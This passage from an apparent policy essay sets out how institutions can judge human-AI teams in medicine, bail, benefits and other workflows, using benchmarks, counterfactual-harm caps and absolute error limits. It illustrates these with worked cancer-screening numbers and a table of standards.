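1. Name the real alternative. An agency that will give all its forms either to staff or to software is choosing one component for every case, so it needs the average-level benchmark. If a clinician can choose whose reading to follow for each patient, or order another test, the case-level benchmark shows how much better choices could achieve. If patients compete for the same staff, the alternatives are whole queues.

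2. Measure the correction opportunity and the override risk. For right-or-wrong decisions, the smaller of the two is the gap between the benchmarks. In Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical datasets, this gap ranges from 8.9% of readings for small-bowel lesions to 16.3% for spinal X-rays, so the choice of benchmark mattered in all of them. With a gap of half a point, it hardly would. Evaluators should measure each type of case separately. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the share of items that only humans got right was relatively large for deception, whereas for bias and fairness the share that only the AI got right was large. A second AI model offered less than the human raters did. An oracle choosing between two models was right on 74.9% of items, compared with 78% to 79% for one choosing between the raters and a model.

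3. Ask whether anything known at decision time shows whom to follow. On items where the AI was unsure, participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their choices therefore revealed little about which suggestions were right. *Careful Judge* (2026) describes a system that defers uncertain cases to a person. It treats the person's answer as correct, so a hospital that evaluated the system this way would never see its override risk. If nothing available at the time distinguishes good advice from bad, the hospital should look for more information or settle for the average-level benchmark.

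4. Weigh severity, reversibility and the chance of appeal. If few people appeal, many errors will stand unless the institution finds them itself. An appeal is also useless if the harm comes before the hearing. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as part of what justifies a useful but risky activity. Money can make up for a wrongly refused refund much better than for a missed tumour.

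5. Check the legal duties. If the law requires a person to consider each case, a low error rate does not satisfy it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real human oversight, including training on cases where the system is known to be wrong and no career penalty for overriding it when managers count throughput. It also cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back, so an institution should check more than once how people use the advice.

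6. Check whether anyone can observe the truth, and how noisy the labels are. Courts cannot calculate the case-level benchmark for people they keep in jail. Noise matters most if the standard allows no harm at all. Suppose a team corrects 700 of a clinician's wrong yes-or-no answers and spoils none of her right ones. If 2% of the labels are wrong at random, it will appear to have spoiled about 14, and a rule that allowed no harm would reject it.

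7. Set the requirement before seeing the results. Otherwise a supplier can choose whichever benchmark its system passes. The requirement should also state how much evidence is enough. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in a group of patients is below 10%, evaluators need at least 29 cancers in that group, with none missed.

### Poor teams that pass and perfect teams that fail

Both benchmarks are relative, so a poor team can do well against either. A supplier can also make the average-level test easier by comparing its product with tired or inexperienced readers.

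Cases that both components get wrong do not count against a team under the case-level benchmark, because they add equally to the team's loss and the oracle's. In Campagner and colleagues' data, the clinician and the AI were both wrong on 20.1% of the heart traces and 4.9% of the spinal X-rays. A team that always followed whichever of them was right would match the oracle and score zero in both studies, although it would be wrong about four times as often on the heart traces.

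Ferrario and colleagues point out that no team can beat an AI system that makes no errors. A team that always follows such a system also makes no errors, yet it fails any test that requires it to outperform the AI. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal target, because organisations would then optimise a relative pass-or-fail measure and neglect the rest of the process.

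An absolute limit on errors avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how good or bad the components are. Neither benchmark can determine what that limit should be. To set it, a hospital could start from the error rates of good services elsewhere and how the errors affect patients.

### A combined requirement

For many high-stakes workflows, a sensible requirement has three parts. Let $\bar t$ be the team's average loss with errors weighted by cost, $S$ the number of severe errors that the person would have avoided alone, and $M_g$ the rate of severe errors in group $g$. The team must satisfy

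$$\bar t \le B_{\text{avg}}, \qquad \frac{S}{n} \le \kappa, \qquad M_g \le \tau \ \text{ for every group } g.$$

The team's average has to be no worse than its best component's, so a team that follows a perfect AI passes. The limit $\kappa$ caps severe counterfactual harm, and $\tau$ is the absolute limit. The hospital has to choose $\kappa$, $\tau$ and the cost weights.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 scans show cancer, and the hospital considers a missed cancer ten times as bad as a false alarm. Teams A and B are each right on 94% of scans, as before, and the table breaks down their errors. The last column shows team B under a new rule that the clinician may not withdraw a cancer flag she recorded before seeing the AI's answer.

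| | Clinician | AI | Team A | Team B | Team B, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 100 | 240 | 80 | 190 | 40 |
| False alarms | 900 | 560 | 520 | 410 | 1,050 |
| Total errors | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 600 | 1,090 |
| Cost, with a miss counted as 10 | 1,900 | 2,960 | 1,320 | 2,310 | 1,450 |
| Missed cancers the clinician would have found alone | 0 | 200 | 20 | 150 | 0 |

If all errors count equally, the AI is the better component with 800 errors, and both teams beat it with 600. When misses and false alarms are weighted by how bad they are, the clinician becomes the better component with a weighted total of 1,900. Team A still passes, but team B fails, as it does whenever a miss is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If the hospital caps severe counterfactual harm at 0.5% of scans, or 50 patients, team A passes with 20 and team B fails with 150.

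The new rule reverses the verdict on team B. Its total errors rise to 1,090, so it would fail if all errors counted equally, but its weighted error total falls to 1,450 and there is no longer any severe counterfactual harm.

Now suppose the hospital also allows no group of patients a miss rate above 10%. Team A misses 8% of all cancers, but it misses 30 of the 200 cancers in patients with scarred lungs, which is 15%. If the clinician and the AI both missed the same 24 of those 30, even an oracle would miss 12%, so no way of choosing between their answers could meet the limit. Withdrawing the AI wouldn't help, because the clinician alone would miss at least those 24. The hospital should give these patients a different test.

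The cap on counterfactual harm can also increase the total harm. If a system prevents 80 missed cancers but causes 60 others, it reduces missed cancers by 20 but exceeds a cap of 50. A hospital that rejects the system for that reason protects the 60 patients but leaves the other 80 with missed cancers. The cap is easiest to defend when a small change to the workflow, such as the rule about flags, would prevent most of the harm. If no such change is known, the hospital would probably do better to use the system and keep looking for one.

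### Standards for ten workflows

Ferrario names no specific low-stakes task for which the average-level benchmark is enough. One candidate is sorting a company's routine emails by department. Suppose 20,000 arrive each day, software misroutes 4% of them, and clerks who check its choices reduce this to 3%. At five seconds per email, the checks take about 28 hours a day. They prevent 200 misrouted emails, which saves 10 hours if each takes three minutes to fix. The team is more accurate than the software, but the company should use the software alone. It doesn't need to know whether the software or the clerk was right about each email, as long as urgent messages have a separate address.

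Ferrario and colleagues formalise this comparison as a *net complementarity gain*,

$$\Delta - \lambda c,$$

where $\Delta$ is the reduction in loss compared with the better component, $c$ is the cost of the interaction and $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution considers worthwhile. They apply the idea to a forensic laboratory that compares voices on recordings. The examiner and the software usually agree, so extra rounds of review gain little accuracy but delay investigations and hearings.

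The table's second column describes the choice the institution faces. The standards and limits are judgements unless the last column gives another basis.

| Workflow | Real alternatives | Main standard | Separate limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine emails | One sorter for all emails | Average level | None | Judgement, with invented figures |
| Forensic voice comparison | Software or examiner, with or without extra review | Average level, less the cost of review | Use only in tested recording conditions | Judgement, based on Ferrario and colleagues' example |
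| Breast screening | One reading procedure for everyone | Average level, with misses weighted | Interval cancers in each group | Judgement; trials measure the averages |
| Diagnosis of one patient | Follow the clinician or the AI, or test again | Case level, as a target | Severe counterfactual harm | Judgement |
| Emergency triage | One order of patients or another | Total harm from waiting | Waits for patients with emergencies | Judgement |
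| Health advice to the public | The person's own plan or the chatbot's advice | Case level, as a target | Emergencies told to wait | Judgement |
| Bail | Judge with or without a risk score | Average level, in each group | Needless detention | Judgement; missing outcomes rule out the case level |
| Benefit debts | Actual or averaged income | Per-case check of income for each fortnight | Total size of wrong debts | Standard from Australian law; limit is a judgement |
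| Satellite-guided landing | Use the signal or declare it unavailable | Absolute limit under each foreseeable fault | Time without service | Aviation practice |
| Irreversible actions by AI agents | One monitor or two | Either monitor can stop the action | Misses on known dangers | Judgement |
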